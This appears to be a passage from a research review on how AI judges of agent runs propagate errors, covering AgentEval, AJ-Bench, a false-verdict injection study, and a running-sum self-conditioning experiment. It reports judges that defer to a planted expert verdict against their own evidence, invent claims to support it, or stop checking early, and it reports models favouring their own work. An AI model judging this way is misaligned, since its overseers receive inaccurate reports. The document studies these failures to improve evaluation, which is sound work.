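| Five extractions, each feeding four checks | 86% |
| One extraction feeding all 20 checks | 97% |

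When checks share a single extraction, more good answers pass under the all-or-nothing rule, because the same number of wrong checks falls on fewer answers. Under a plain average, the mean stays at 0.97 but the worst cases are far worse. Fewer than 1% of perfect answers would lose more than 15 points if errors were independent, while 3% would drop to zero with the shared extraction.

When an answer has several defects, sharing an Extractor removes some of the protection that extra checks provide. Suppose an answer recommends a wardrobe that is both too wide and too expensive, then mentions a suitable one as an alternative. If the Extractor picks the alternative, the width and price checks both pass. If each check misses a defect 10% of the time, the judge would accept the answer about 0.6% of the time when the misses are independent and about 6% of the time when they always happen together.

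None of the seven judge errors in the human evaluation came from the Extractor, which suggests that such cases are uncommon. But the evaluation covered only 30 answers, so it could have missed them even if they occurred in as many as 10% of answers.

An agentic judge can create the same dependence without a separate extraction tool. In their main comparisons, Dücker and colleagues had Gandalf grade about half of each rubric in one session so it could reuse files it had already inspected. This saves money, but a misread spreadsheet could affect dozens of verdicts. Peng and colleagues found that judging four or five requirements in one call made every model they tested less accurate on coding runs, often by more than ten points. They attribute this to the burden of making several decisions over a long record. Their results do not show whether one misreading affected several verdicts. Letting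 the same judge vote several times helped at first, but could not correct the judge's consistent mistakes.

### How AgentEval traces a failure to its root

A dependency graph can also help find where a failure began. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) does this for agents in customer service, data analysis and document processing. It turns the record of a run into a graph in which each step is a node, with arrows connecting it to the earlier steps it depends on. GPT-4o then scores each step from 1 to 5. For most kinds of step, a score below 3 counts as a failure, but for choosing a tool's parameters the threshold is 2.5.

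The system goes through the steps in order and checks the direct parents of each failed step. If no parent failed, it labels the step a root cause. If any parent failed, it labels the failure as inherited from the lowest-scoring parent. Suppose four steps in a chain score 4.6, 1.2, 2.1 and 1.8. The second is the root cause because the step before it passed, and the last two are inherited failures.

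Guo and colleagues call this a practical heuristic, not causal inference. A step's failure counts as inherited if its parent failed, even if the step also has a fault of its own. Errors can also pass through steps that look fine, because the judge scores most steps given the input they received. In the earlier example of the outdated results file, this method would ideally find one failure and no inherited ones, even though all three verdicts were wrong.

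Across 450 runs, the system found 847 failed steps. It labelled 312 as root causes and 535, or 63%, as inherited. These figures cover errors in the agents' work, so they do not directly measure how a judge's own errors spread.

The paper also reports a downstream amplification factor of 3.2 for "context loss", in which information disappears between steps or the agent ignores it. Guo and colleagues give no formula for this factor, but they report in the appendix that failure chains beginning with context loss average 3.2 steps, so the factor is probably just that length. Chains average 2.1 steps across all failures and 1.4 steps for failed tool calls. If the factor is chain length, it does not mean that context loss makes later failures 3.2 times as likely, and it depends partly on the length of the workflows, which averaged only about five steps.

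To see which components mattered, Guo and colleagues removed them one at a time and compared the results with human labels on 150 runs:

| Version | Failed steps detected | Root causes correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89% | 72% |
| Without the graph | 67% | 38% |
| Fixed rules in place of the model judge | 62% | 51% |
| Without the failure categories | 82% | 54% |
| Without scored examples in the judge's prompt | 85% | 68% |

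They conclude that the graph contributes most. This is true for finding root causes, where removing the graph lowers performance by 34 percentage points. For detecting failures, replacing the model judge with rules lowers performance by 27 points, compared with 22 for removing the graph.

The graph probably improves detection because it also determines which earlier outputs the judge sees. The system applies the root-cause labels only after scoring a step, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement. Guo and colleagues withheld the judge's scores for earlier steps so that it would not lean towards agreeing with them. The improvement is therefore evidence for showing a judge the earlier outputs, but not for showing it the earlier scores.

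### When the step judge is wrong

Although the judge never sees its earlier scores, the tracing rule uses them. One wrong score can therefore change the label on a step that the judge scored correctly. Suppose A causes B to fail, and B causes C to fail:

| Judge's mistake | What the system reports |
|---|---|
| Passes A | B is the root cause |
| Passes B | A and C are separate root causes |
| Passes C | A is the root cause, with a shorter chain |
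| Fails a sound step just before A | The sound step is the root cause, and A inherited its failure |

If the judge catches each failed step 89% of the time, independently, it catches all four failed steps in a chain only 63% of the time, so the counts of root causes and the chain lengths, including the factor of 3.2, depend on the judge.

Guo and colleagues tried weaker judges, but they did not plant wrong scores to measure their effect. With Llama 3 70B in place of GPT-4o, detection fell from 89% to 80% and root-cause accuracy from 72% to 61%. Making the threshold stricter or more lenient also reduced root-cause accuracy. When the full system identified the wrong root cause, it was within one step of the right one in 72% of cases, which is often close enough for an engineer debugging the agent.

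They also replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs and had the same judge rescore the later steps. The scores improved in 26 of those runs. This supports the root-cause labels, but the test could miss a systematic error by the judge that affected the scores both before and after the change.

A wrong step score also affects the score for the whole workflow. The system uses a weighted harmonic mean,

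Q = Σwᵢ / Σ(wᵢ/qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the score of step i, and wᵢ is one plus the number of steps that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In a chain of five steps, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If every step deserves a 5 but the judge gives the last one a 1, the workflow's score drops from 5 to 3.9. If the judge makes the same mistake on the first step, the score drops to 2.1. An ordinary average would be 4.2 in both cases.

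## AJ-Bench: whether more tool calls make a judge more or less accurate

Each extra check is another chance for a judge to go wrong, but a judge that stops too early may miss information and have to guess. *AJ-Bench* tests both sides of this trade-off. A team from two universities and the Chinese delivery company Meituan released it in April 2026, and it appeared in the Findings of ACL that July. One judge became more accurate when the team let it investigate for longer.

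### What the judge has to establish

AJ-Bench has 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs of AI agents attempting them. The judge must decide whether the agent succeeded or, for search tasks, whether each item in the agent's answer is correct.

| Domain | Tasks | Runs | What the judge must establish | Source of the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 61 | 183 | Whether the facts and links in an answer hold up | Human annotators for "deep" tasks, a majority vote of six models for "wide" tasks |
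| Data systems | 42 | 229 | Whether files or database records ended up as the task required | Test scripts, then a manual check |
| Graphical interfaces | 52 | 104 | Whether the agent edited a PowerPoint, Word or Excel file as asked | Scripts that compare the result with a reference file, then manual inspection of every run |

Deep search tasks require several linked research steps, while wide search tasks require collecting many facts into a table. The labels for wide tasks are the least reliable because six models can make the same mistake, but these labels cover only 27 runs.

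For the data and interface tasks, AJ-Bench replays the agent's recorded actions so that the judge can explore a live copy of the environment as the agent left it. Failed interface runs tend to be longer than successful ones, so AJ-Bench includes some long successes and short failures. Otherwise, a judge could score well from run length alone.

In search tasks, the model acting as judge first summarises each web page, and only the summary enters the evaluation state. If the summary gets a date wrong, the judge has no correct version to compare it with unless it opens the page again.

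### What access to the environment added

AJ-Bench compares judges that only read the record with judges that could also use tools, which the model chose itself. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over three runs. F1 here combines the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of successful work that it passed.

| Category | gpt-5-mini, reading only | gpt-5-mini, with tools | deepseek-v3.2, reading only | deepseek-v3.2, with tools |
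|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised the average by about 13 points for both models. For gpt-5-mini, the gains were about 24 points on interface tasks, 6 on search and 4 on data systems. For deepseek-v3.2, the gains were about 14, 14 and 9 points. The average gives the 24 Word runs as much weight as the 156 deep search runs. Weighting the categories by number of runs gives gains of 9.5 points for gpt-5-mini and 13.7 for deepseek-v3.2.

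With tools, deepseek-v3.2 scored higher than all 13 models that only read. But gpt-5-mini with tools scored lower than the best of those 13, Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 75.1.

Some weak judges also get respectable F1 scores. The published error rates imply that half of the office runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would score 66.7 on them. It would score about 62 on files and 64 on databases. Several reading-only judges scored lower than this pass-everything judge, and gpt-5-mini with tools scored only about three points higher on databases.

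Tools didn't reduce every kind of mistake. On file tasks, deepseek-v3.2 wrongly failed 30% of successful runs when it only read them and 9% when it had tools, but it passed about half of the failed runs either way. On deep search, tools cut its false fails from 49% to 17% but raised its false passes from 21% to 36%. The 19-point F1 gain therefore came partly from passing more runs, and balanced accuracy rose by only about eight points.

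AJ-Bench reports that agentic judges consistently did better, which is true of the main comparison but not of every test. In tests of four other models on three categories, tools helped in 11 of 12 cases, the exception being Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file tasks, whose score fell from 69.8 to 62.7. With a rebuilt judge that wrote out its reasoning before each action, gpt-5-mini with tools scored 51.1 on wide search, almost ten points below its reading-only score.

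### Raising the limit on turns

AJ-Bench tests the effect of run length by capping the deepseek-v3.2 judge at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 turns on the PowerPoint, Word, Excel and file tasks. A turn is one response from the model, so the cap doesn't set an exact number of tool calls or amount of evidence returned. In a published file-system run, for example, the judge opens several files in one step.

F1 rose with the limit on tool calls in all four categories. The biggest gains came from raising the lowest limits, and Word and PowerPoint benefited most from longer investigations. AJ-Bench plots the scores without giving exact values for the gains, but it reports no drop in accuracy at any limit.

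Some of the improvement at low turn limits may have little to do with evidence. The judge's instructions for office tasks require at least two evidence-gathering actions before the verdict. Unless the team changed them for this test, a judge with one turn couldn't comply. The paper also doesn't explain what happens when a judge reaches its limit without a verdict. If that counts as a wrong answer, a higher limit would improve the score just by letting more judges finish.

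One of the published failures shows how this could happen. An agent had to rename a file to "answer.html" but never did. The judge looked for the file and reported that it didn't exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The team suspects that the judge ran out of tokens before giving its verdict, or that the software picked up an earlier output.

### Why accuracy can rise with length

The pⁿ formula gives the chance that a run contains no mistakes, which is not the same as the chance of a correct verdict. A judge with no evidence can make no errors in its checks and still be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge guesses correctly 60% of the time until it finds a decisive piece of evidence. Each turn has a chance q of finding that evidence and a chance e of introducing an error that reduces the verdict to a coin toss. If the judge always uses all n turns, its accuracy is

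A(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ × [1 − 0.4(1 − q)ⁿ] + ½ × [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ]

The first term covers runs without an error, and the second covers the rest. The table uses q = 20% and e = 2%, and also includes a judge that stops as soon as it has the evidence.

| Limit on turns | Judge uses every turn | Judge stops once it has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 73% | 74% |
| 4 | 81% | 82% |
| 8 | 87% | 90% |
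| 16 | 85% | 95% |
| 32 | 76% | 95% |

The judge that uses every turn is most accurate at ten turns. After that, it has usually found what it needed, and further turns mostly add errors. The judge that stops early doesn't become less accurate when allowed more turns, because it uses fewer than five on average even with a limit of 32.

The *AJ-Bench* results look more like the right-hand column. They don't show that a judge could take 32 turns every time without losing accuracy, because *AJ-Bench* doesn't report how many turns the judge used at each limit. Errors may have been rare, the judge may have repaired them, or it may have stopped before they accumulated.

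Real judges also don't always recognize when they have the decisive evidence. The judge in the outdated results file example would have stopped early and been wrong. Some extra turns also add very little. In a published PowerPoint run, the judge clicks on an image in its second step to check its position, then clicks on the same image again in its sixth and last step.

### Imposed and chosen length

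A turn limit, if it is low enough to matter, determines how long the judge investigates. Otherwise, the judge decides when to stop, and it tends to make more tool calls on hard cases. Comparing its short and long runs can therefore give a misleading picture of how the number of calls affects accuracy.

For example, suppose a judge makes three calls on easy cases and gets 95% of them right, but makes 12 calls on hard cases and gets 70% right. If it would have got only 55% of the hard cases right after three calls, the other nine calls added 15 points. An engineer reading the logs might still conclude that the judge should investigate less, because the longer runs are 25 points less accurate than the shorter ones. *AJ-Bench* avoids this problem by testing the same cases under different limits.

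The association can also go the other way. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports on a judge that could choose to run Python up to three times per case. It averaged 1.60 calls when its verdict was right (median one) and 1.34 when its verdict was wrong (median zero). The paper suggests that somewhat more tool use helps the judge verify correctly, but cases that a short calculation can settle may also be easier to judge. The three-call cap also limits how long runs on hard cases can get.

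### More reasoning between calls

A judge can also do more work by reasoning for longer before it acts or decides. *AJ-Bench* varied the amount of reasoning separately from the limit on turns.

| Category | gpt-5-mini, low effort | gpt-5-mini, medium | gpt-5-mini, high | deepseek-v3.2, thinking off | deepseek-v3.2, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 65.9 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
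| Deep search | 75.7 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| Files | 67.5 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 68.8 |
| Databases | 67.3 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| PowerPoint | 76.3 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Word | 72.2 | 72.0 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 81.9 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 86.5 |
| Average | 72.4 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 77.1 |

Medium effort beat low effort in every category except Word, where the two were practically equal. High effort beat medium only in the two search categories. The team concludes that stronger reasoning isn't the same as the ability to use tools well and interpret their output, which seems right but incomplete.

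The evidence that more reasoning does harm is weak. The team says deepseek-v3.2 did worse with thinking on, but the averages differ by only 0.2 points, while the score with thinking off has a reported spread of about 1.4 points across its three runs. The eight-point drop on Word between medium and high effort is based on only 24 runs. If each score comes from a single pass through them, as the values suggest, the drop reflects one more wrong verdict, with eight at high effort and seven at medium.

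AJ-Bench doesn't report how many tool calls the judge made at each level of reasoning effort. A model that reasons for longer might make fewer calls because its confidence is already high enough, or more because it finds more to check. So these results can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of a change in the evidence the judge collected.

### What the judges got wrong

AJ-Bench sorts the failures of the deepseek-v3.2 judge into four types: missing tool calls, wrong tools, misread outputs and wrong reasoning from correct evidence. With thinking off, misread outputs were the most common type in six of the seven categories, causing roughly half to two thirds of failures. In the seventh, deep search, wrong reasoning caused 54% of failures and misread outputs caused 40%. Missing tool calls never accounted for more than about 22% of failures in any category.

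Giving the judge more turns can directly fix a missing tool call, but not necessarily a misreading. The percentages don't show when in a run the judge misread something or whether later steps relied on that misreading, so they can't be used to count cases of error propagation.

None of the three failures the team describes in detail clearly shows that an early misreading decided the verdict. The closest case involves a bug in the code of VoteNet, a neural network that finds objects in 3D scans, where one layer expected 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent left that line alone and made an unrelated edit elsewhere in the file. The judge read the whole file and put great effort into tracing the code related to the agent's edit, but never checked the faulty layer. The team classes this as a misread output, though it also says the judge lacked the knowledge to find the bug. The agent's edit misdirected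 the judge, and the team mentions no specific result that the judge misread.

In another case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files correctly and found seven pairs, which was all the evidence it needed. It then considered the strict reading of the task, under which both copies should have moved, but wrongly decided that the agent's interpretation was defensible.

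## A false preliminary verdict shown to judges with tools

The failures in *AJ-Bench* do not show what the judge would have concluded without its mistake. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a team from the University of Utah and Amazon tested this by giving judges a false verdict before they began work, leaving their tools in place, and comparing the results with runs of the same judges on the same cases without that verdict. Judges shown the false verdict got about a quarter of the cases wrong that they had otherwise judged correctly.

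### The experiment

The false verdict was a short note in the judge's instructions, presented as the confident conclusion of an expert who had already reviewed the run. It included no reasons or evidence, and the judge could still check everything for itself.

Each judge first assessed each case three times without a note, and the team took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the case three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. The main measure is the harmful flip rate, which is the share of cases the judge got wrong with the note among those it got right without it. The note was false in all of these cases because it contradicted a correct verdict.

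The team tested two Claude models from Anthropic and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the five datasets came from AJ-Bench. The other two were Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes for real software projects). The table shows the harmful flip rates, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Cases | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
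|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 82–83 | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| Files | 129 | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Deep search | 156 | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Command-line tasks | 111–112 | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Bug fixes | 500 | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| Average of the five datasets | | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |
| All cases pooled | | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |

The team's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches the average for Opus 4.7. The highest rate in the table is 77%, but it is based on only 47 cases.

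Accuracy without the note did not reliably predict how well a judge would resist a false one. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four at 76.3%, but its accuracy would fall to 47.0% if a false note accompanied every case it would otherwise get right. Sonnet 4.6's would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%. Sonnet's advantage may be partly an artefact, because it had produced the runs in the command-line and bug-fix datasets and the team suspects that it favoured its own work.

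On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than a false claim of success did. In deep search, the rates were 53% and 14%. Bug fixes were the exception, at 21% for false claims of failure and 36% for false claims of success.

### How many verdicts would have changed anyway

Some of the changes may come from noise between runs and not from the note. The team attributes every change to the note on the grounds that a majority of three removes this noise, but it removes only some of it. If a judge gets a case right 90% of the time, a new majority of three will still be wrong about 3% of the time, rising to about 10% if the judge is right 80% of the time. In one of the published examples, the judge was already split two to one without the note.

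The paper reports no second set of three runs without the note, which would have measured how often verdicts change by chance. Its other results give a rough upper limit. Judges changed 11% of their correct verdicts on average when shown a much milder note, compared with 31% for the main note. Unless the milder note made judges more consistent, chance explains at most 11 of those 31 percentage points, and the main note explains at least 20. On bug fixes, Sonnet 4.6 changed only 3% of its correct verdicts even with the main note, so its chance rate there was probably very low.

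*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) corrects for chance in tests of judges without tools. In one test, a claim of authority changed 9 to 32 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, depending on the language model. A neutral note changed at most 4, so the judges were probably not reacting merely to an extra sentence in the prompt.

### Deferring, inventing and stopping early

To find out why verdicts changed, the team gave three models the correct answer and the judge's runs with and without the note. The models, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.7, voted on which of three failures best explained each harmful change. Opus 4.7 was also one of the judges under test.

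The most common failure in the Claude judges was deference, which the team calls over-trust. The judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then gives the opposite verdict. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the new rows, checked the required fields and compared individual records with the source. It wrote that the evidence was clear, then recounted the rows because the preliminary verdict contradicted its finding. Everything still matched, but the judge failed the run, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

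Sometimes a judge invents support for the note instead. One agent had correctly sorted nine files into three folders by size, and the judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. The judge then claimed that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real check would probably be run elsewhere, even though its own command had shown that the backup folder was the one being evaluated.

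In the remaining failure, the judge stops early. An agent had to analyse a company database of about 300,000 employees, but it invented a table of 12 employees and analysed that instead. Without the note claiming success, the judge queried the original tables, noticed the difference in size and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it saw the original tables in a list but never opened them. It made 11 tool calls instead of 30 and rated the work 95% complete.

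Deference accounted for 67% of harmful changes in Sonnet and 75% in Opus. (The paper calls the Opus model 4.7 in some places and 4.6 in others.) Early stopping accounted for about 11% across the two Claude judges, which leaves roughly 14% to 22% for invented support. The two open-weight models' failures were spread more evenly across the three types.

These shares come from a subset of the runs and cover up to eight kinds of judgment, including ratings of overall quality. Only task success had an external check. For the other judgments, the team used the three models as an imperfect substitute for ground truth, so some of the "harmful" changes may not have been errors.

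A human check supports the main finding. Three annotators classified 97 harmful changes to success-or-failure verdicts without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to deference, 18% to early stopping and 9% to invention. The models had labeled 26 of the 97 changes as invention, compared with nine for the annotators, so the models probably overstated how often judges made things up.

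Deference can also be hard to tell apart from honest disagreement. In one case, an agent described a museum's erhu as a huqin, the wider family of instruments. The judge found the same facts with and without the note, but rejected the description only when it saw the note. The team counts this as deference, but either reading is defensible.

### What this means for the claim that tools protect a judge

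Early stopping is the only one of these errors that comes from gathering too little evidence. In the employee database, one more query would have exposed the problem, so requiring the judge to check the source tables might have led to a correct verdict. In the customer database, the judge had already made the decisive check, and another query would have returned the same 200 rows.

Each failure occurs at a different step of the judging loop from the first section. Early stopping is a fault in the policy π, which chooses the next check. Invention occurs when the update u adds a claim to the evaluation state without support from any tool result. Deference is a fault in g, which turns the final state into a verdict. Tools improve the results oₜ that go into the state, but they don't determine how much weight g gives those results against a false verdict in the same state.

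Tools can therefore protect a judge from errors caused by missing facts, which the *AJ-Bench* results suggest are common. They help much less when the judge has the fact but discounts it, so a wrong early verdict can change the final one even if every later check is carried out correctly.

The experiment doesn't show whether tools reduced the note's effect, because the team didn't run the same judges without tools. Results from other studies can't answer this either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested judges without tools on an industry classification task and included a wrong earlier label in the case's metadata. The label turned about 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones. That is lower than most of the rates in the table above, but the models, tasks and notes differed.

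The team also reports that both Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in longer runs, and concludes that the note affects judges most when they investigate hardest. But the correlations for the Claude judges are weak (about 0.2), and the open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. Since the judges chose how long to investigate, hard cases may explain both the longer runs and the extra changes. A judge that notices a conflict between the note and the evidence may also spend extra turns trying to resolve it, as in the customer database case. The results therefore don't show that making a judge investigate longer would make it more likely to defer.

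### Safeguards and their cost

The team tried four safeguards on Sonnet 4.6:

- a warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion
- a requirement to cite specific evidence for each criterion
- a page of guidance on judging, distilled from the judge's past runs
- a second pass without tools that overturned any fail verdict that cited no specific observed failure

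The note was true whenever the judge would otherwise have been wrong, so it sometimes helped. The table therefore includes the helpful flip rate, the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected. The last column combines the two rates for a judge that gets 75 of 100 cases right without a note, roughly Sonnet's accuracy, and then receives a note that contradicts its verdict in every case.

| Safeguard | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change in correct verdicts per 100 |
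|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | −0.8 |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% | −7.3 |
| Guidance | 8% | 13% | −2.8 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −4.8 |

The team stresses that the safeguards cut helpful flips by more percentage points than harmful ones, which is true of all except the second pass. But correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones three to one, so the warning still removes most of the net loss. Requiring judges to cite evidence gives a slightly worse result than using no safeguard. A judge can cite real evidence and still interpret it to fit the note.

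The value of the warning depends on how often such notes are right. Suppose a note is right with probability a, independently of whether the judge is right, and has no effect when it agrees with the judge. Per 100 cases, the warning prevents 0.75 × (1 − a) × 13 harmful changes by the same judge, but it also prevents 0.25 × a × 18 corrections. These are equal when a is about 68%, so the warning improves accuracy only when a is lower than that. Some deference is therefore reasonable if the reviewer is an expert, though it is hard to defend when the judge has just counted all 200 rows.

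The warning may work less well elsewhere, because the team wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that telling a judge to disregard the metadata did not reduce the overall shift in its scores, although it somewhat improved accuracy in their industry test.

Hiding the note would prevent all of the harm, but it would also prevent the corrections. About a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In one search task, a website blocked the page the judge needed. Without the note, the judge assumed the agent's claim was plausible. With the note, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the claim was false.

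### When the wrong verdict is the judge's own

The wrong verdict here came from a supposed expert, whereas in ordinary error propagation it comes from the judge itself. This difference could bias the estimate in either direction.

An outside note may have too much influence. The judge can't see the expert's reasoning and may assume that the expert knew something the judge doesn't. The judge's own intermediate verdicts usually appear beside their supporting evidence, and each covers one requirement instead of the whole run. Models can also overreact to disagreement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models quiz questions and then showed them advice that supposedly came from another model. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the main model they studied lowered its confidence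 2 to 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated reliability justified.

The same study also gives a reason to expect the opposite bias. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when that answer was hidden. When advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. A judge might also tend to keep its own earlier verdict. In a trivial task, choosing the even number from a pair, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, so a model does not always keep a mistake it can see. The study tested older models on quiz questions, not as judges.

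Models seem to be worse at spotting errors in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that they often missed their own errors but corrected the same errors when these appeared to come from outside. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code changes and actions that appeared either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier turn. The models tended to rate the same item more favourably when it was in their own turn. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the item, while telling the model that it was the author made little difference. All these results concern a model's own answers or work, so applying them to a judge's verdicts is an inference.

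An honest mistake is also likely to be consistent with the judge's other beliefs. The note in the experiment always contradicted what the judge would have concluded, so further checks tended to expose the conflict. A judge that has opened an outdated results file sees no conflict that would lead it to look for another file. The experiment therefore probably overstates how readily judges abandon evidence that contradicts an early verdict, and understates how often they never find such evidence. It is unknown which effect is larger.

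A direct test would start with runs in which a judge reached a wrong intermediate verdict on its own. The experimenter would copy each run at that point and continue it under four conditions. The first would leave the verdict in the judge's own earlier turn. The second would present the same words as a note from an outside reviewer. The third would remove the verdict and the reasoning behind it, and the fourth would replace the verdict with the correct one. As in the memory test outlined earlier, the files and tools would stay the same, and each condition would need several runs.

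Comparing the judge's own verdict with the outside note would show how much the source matters, and comparing it with the removed verdict would show how much harm the mistake does. The test should use mistakes the judge really made, since Khullar and colleagues found weaker effects for text that a model had not written. Scoring each later requirement separately would show whether the mistake spread, which the memory ablation on DevAI could not. Repeating the test without tools would show how much the tools protect the judge.

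## A running-sum experiment: what a model's own past errors do to its next steps

The simple models in the first section treat every step as equally reliable, however many mistakes came before it. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption by having language models add up a list of numbers, a task with few other sources of error. The models made more mistakes when their earlier turns in the conversation contained wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. The experiment tested addition rather than judging, so the results apply to judges only by inference.

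### Two ways to score a running total

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word and must look up that word's number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. The prompt supplies both the plan (which word comes next) and the facts (the dictionary), so a wrong total can't come from bad planning or missing knowledge.

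Here is an invented run:

| Turn | Word and value | Correct total | Model's answer | Step right? | Run still free of error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river, 40 | 40 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | chair, −15 | 25 | 35 | No | No |
| 3 | bread, 22 | 47 | 57 | Yes | No |
| 4 | cloud, 8 | 55 | 65 | Yes | No |

Step accuracy measures how often the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy measures how often it reaches a given turn without any mistake. The slip in turn 2 therefore lowers step accuracy only at that turn, although every later total is off by ten. Error propagation, in which the model carries a wrong value forward, looks like fresh mistakes in a failed run, but only fresh mistakes lower step accuracy.

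Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the formula in the first section, its average step accuracy was about 95.5% or lower.

The first step is an easy test because the total starts at zero, so the right answer is the number in the dictionary. But the models were also nearly perfect at looking up numbers alone and at adding pairs of numbers alone. Their accuracy declined slowly over the steps when they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models seem to have difficulty keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

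Self-conditioning can't explain the 15-turn result, because task accuracy measures each run only up to its first mistake, and until then the model has no past mistakes to influence it. Self-conditioning instead affects how many more mistakes follow the first. If a judge gives an all-or-nothing verdict, these extra mistakes may not change the verdict, but they still distort the judge's list of failed requirements.

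### Changing the history

Step accuracy fell as the runs went on, which may have been because the conversation grew longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history is entirely correct, past mistakes can't explain a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100. Every version of the history is equally long, so any further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers in the history rises isn't due to length.

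Both effects appeared. The second comparison is cleaner because turn 100 differs from turn 1 in difficulty as well as length. The total usually has three digits by then, which makes the addition a little harder.

Larger models lost much less accuracy as the task got longer. Given a correct history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues conclude that increasing model size does not reduce self-conditioning, and one of their captions says that it makes self-conditioning worse. The caption's claim needs some caution, because a model that starts near 100% can lose more accuracy than one that starts lower.

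They suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a long series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related effect outside arithmetic. Accuracy dropped by between 10% and 42% after one earlier mistake in the context, and by between 24% and 62% after five. When the models answered multiple-choice questions wrongly, they often repeated a wrong answer they had just seen. This effect is partly copying, whereas the running sum gives a model little to copy because the right total keeps changing.

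### Thinking, shorter histories, self-checks and votes

Thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, did not self-condition. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the answers in their history were all wrong or all correct.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have started fresh on each turn because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Presumably the models rebuilt the total from the words, which were all still in the conversation. If so, each answer came from a new check of the whole list instead of building on the previous answer.

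Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not give the same protection. Gemma3 models still got worse as the share of errors grew, even when the wrong answers came with matching faulty reasoning. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the context because they stopped reasoning without it. The comparison can't show whether thinking models are protected by their training or by not seeing their earlier reasoning.

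*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined mistakes by four reasoning models on mathematics problems. In 89% of the reasoning errors, the model built on an early mistake and failed to correct it when reflecting later. So a model that ignores a wrong answer from an earlier turn may still fail to correct one in its current reasoning.

Removing old turns also helped. When Gemma3 12B was given only its most recent turns, it did better with fewer of them. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But it doesn't correct mistakes, so if the latest total is wrong, the model keeps adding to it.

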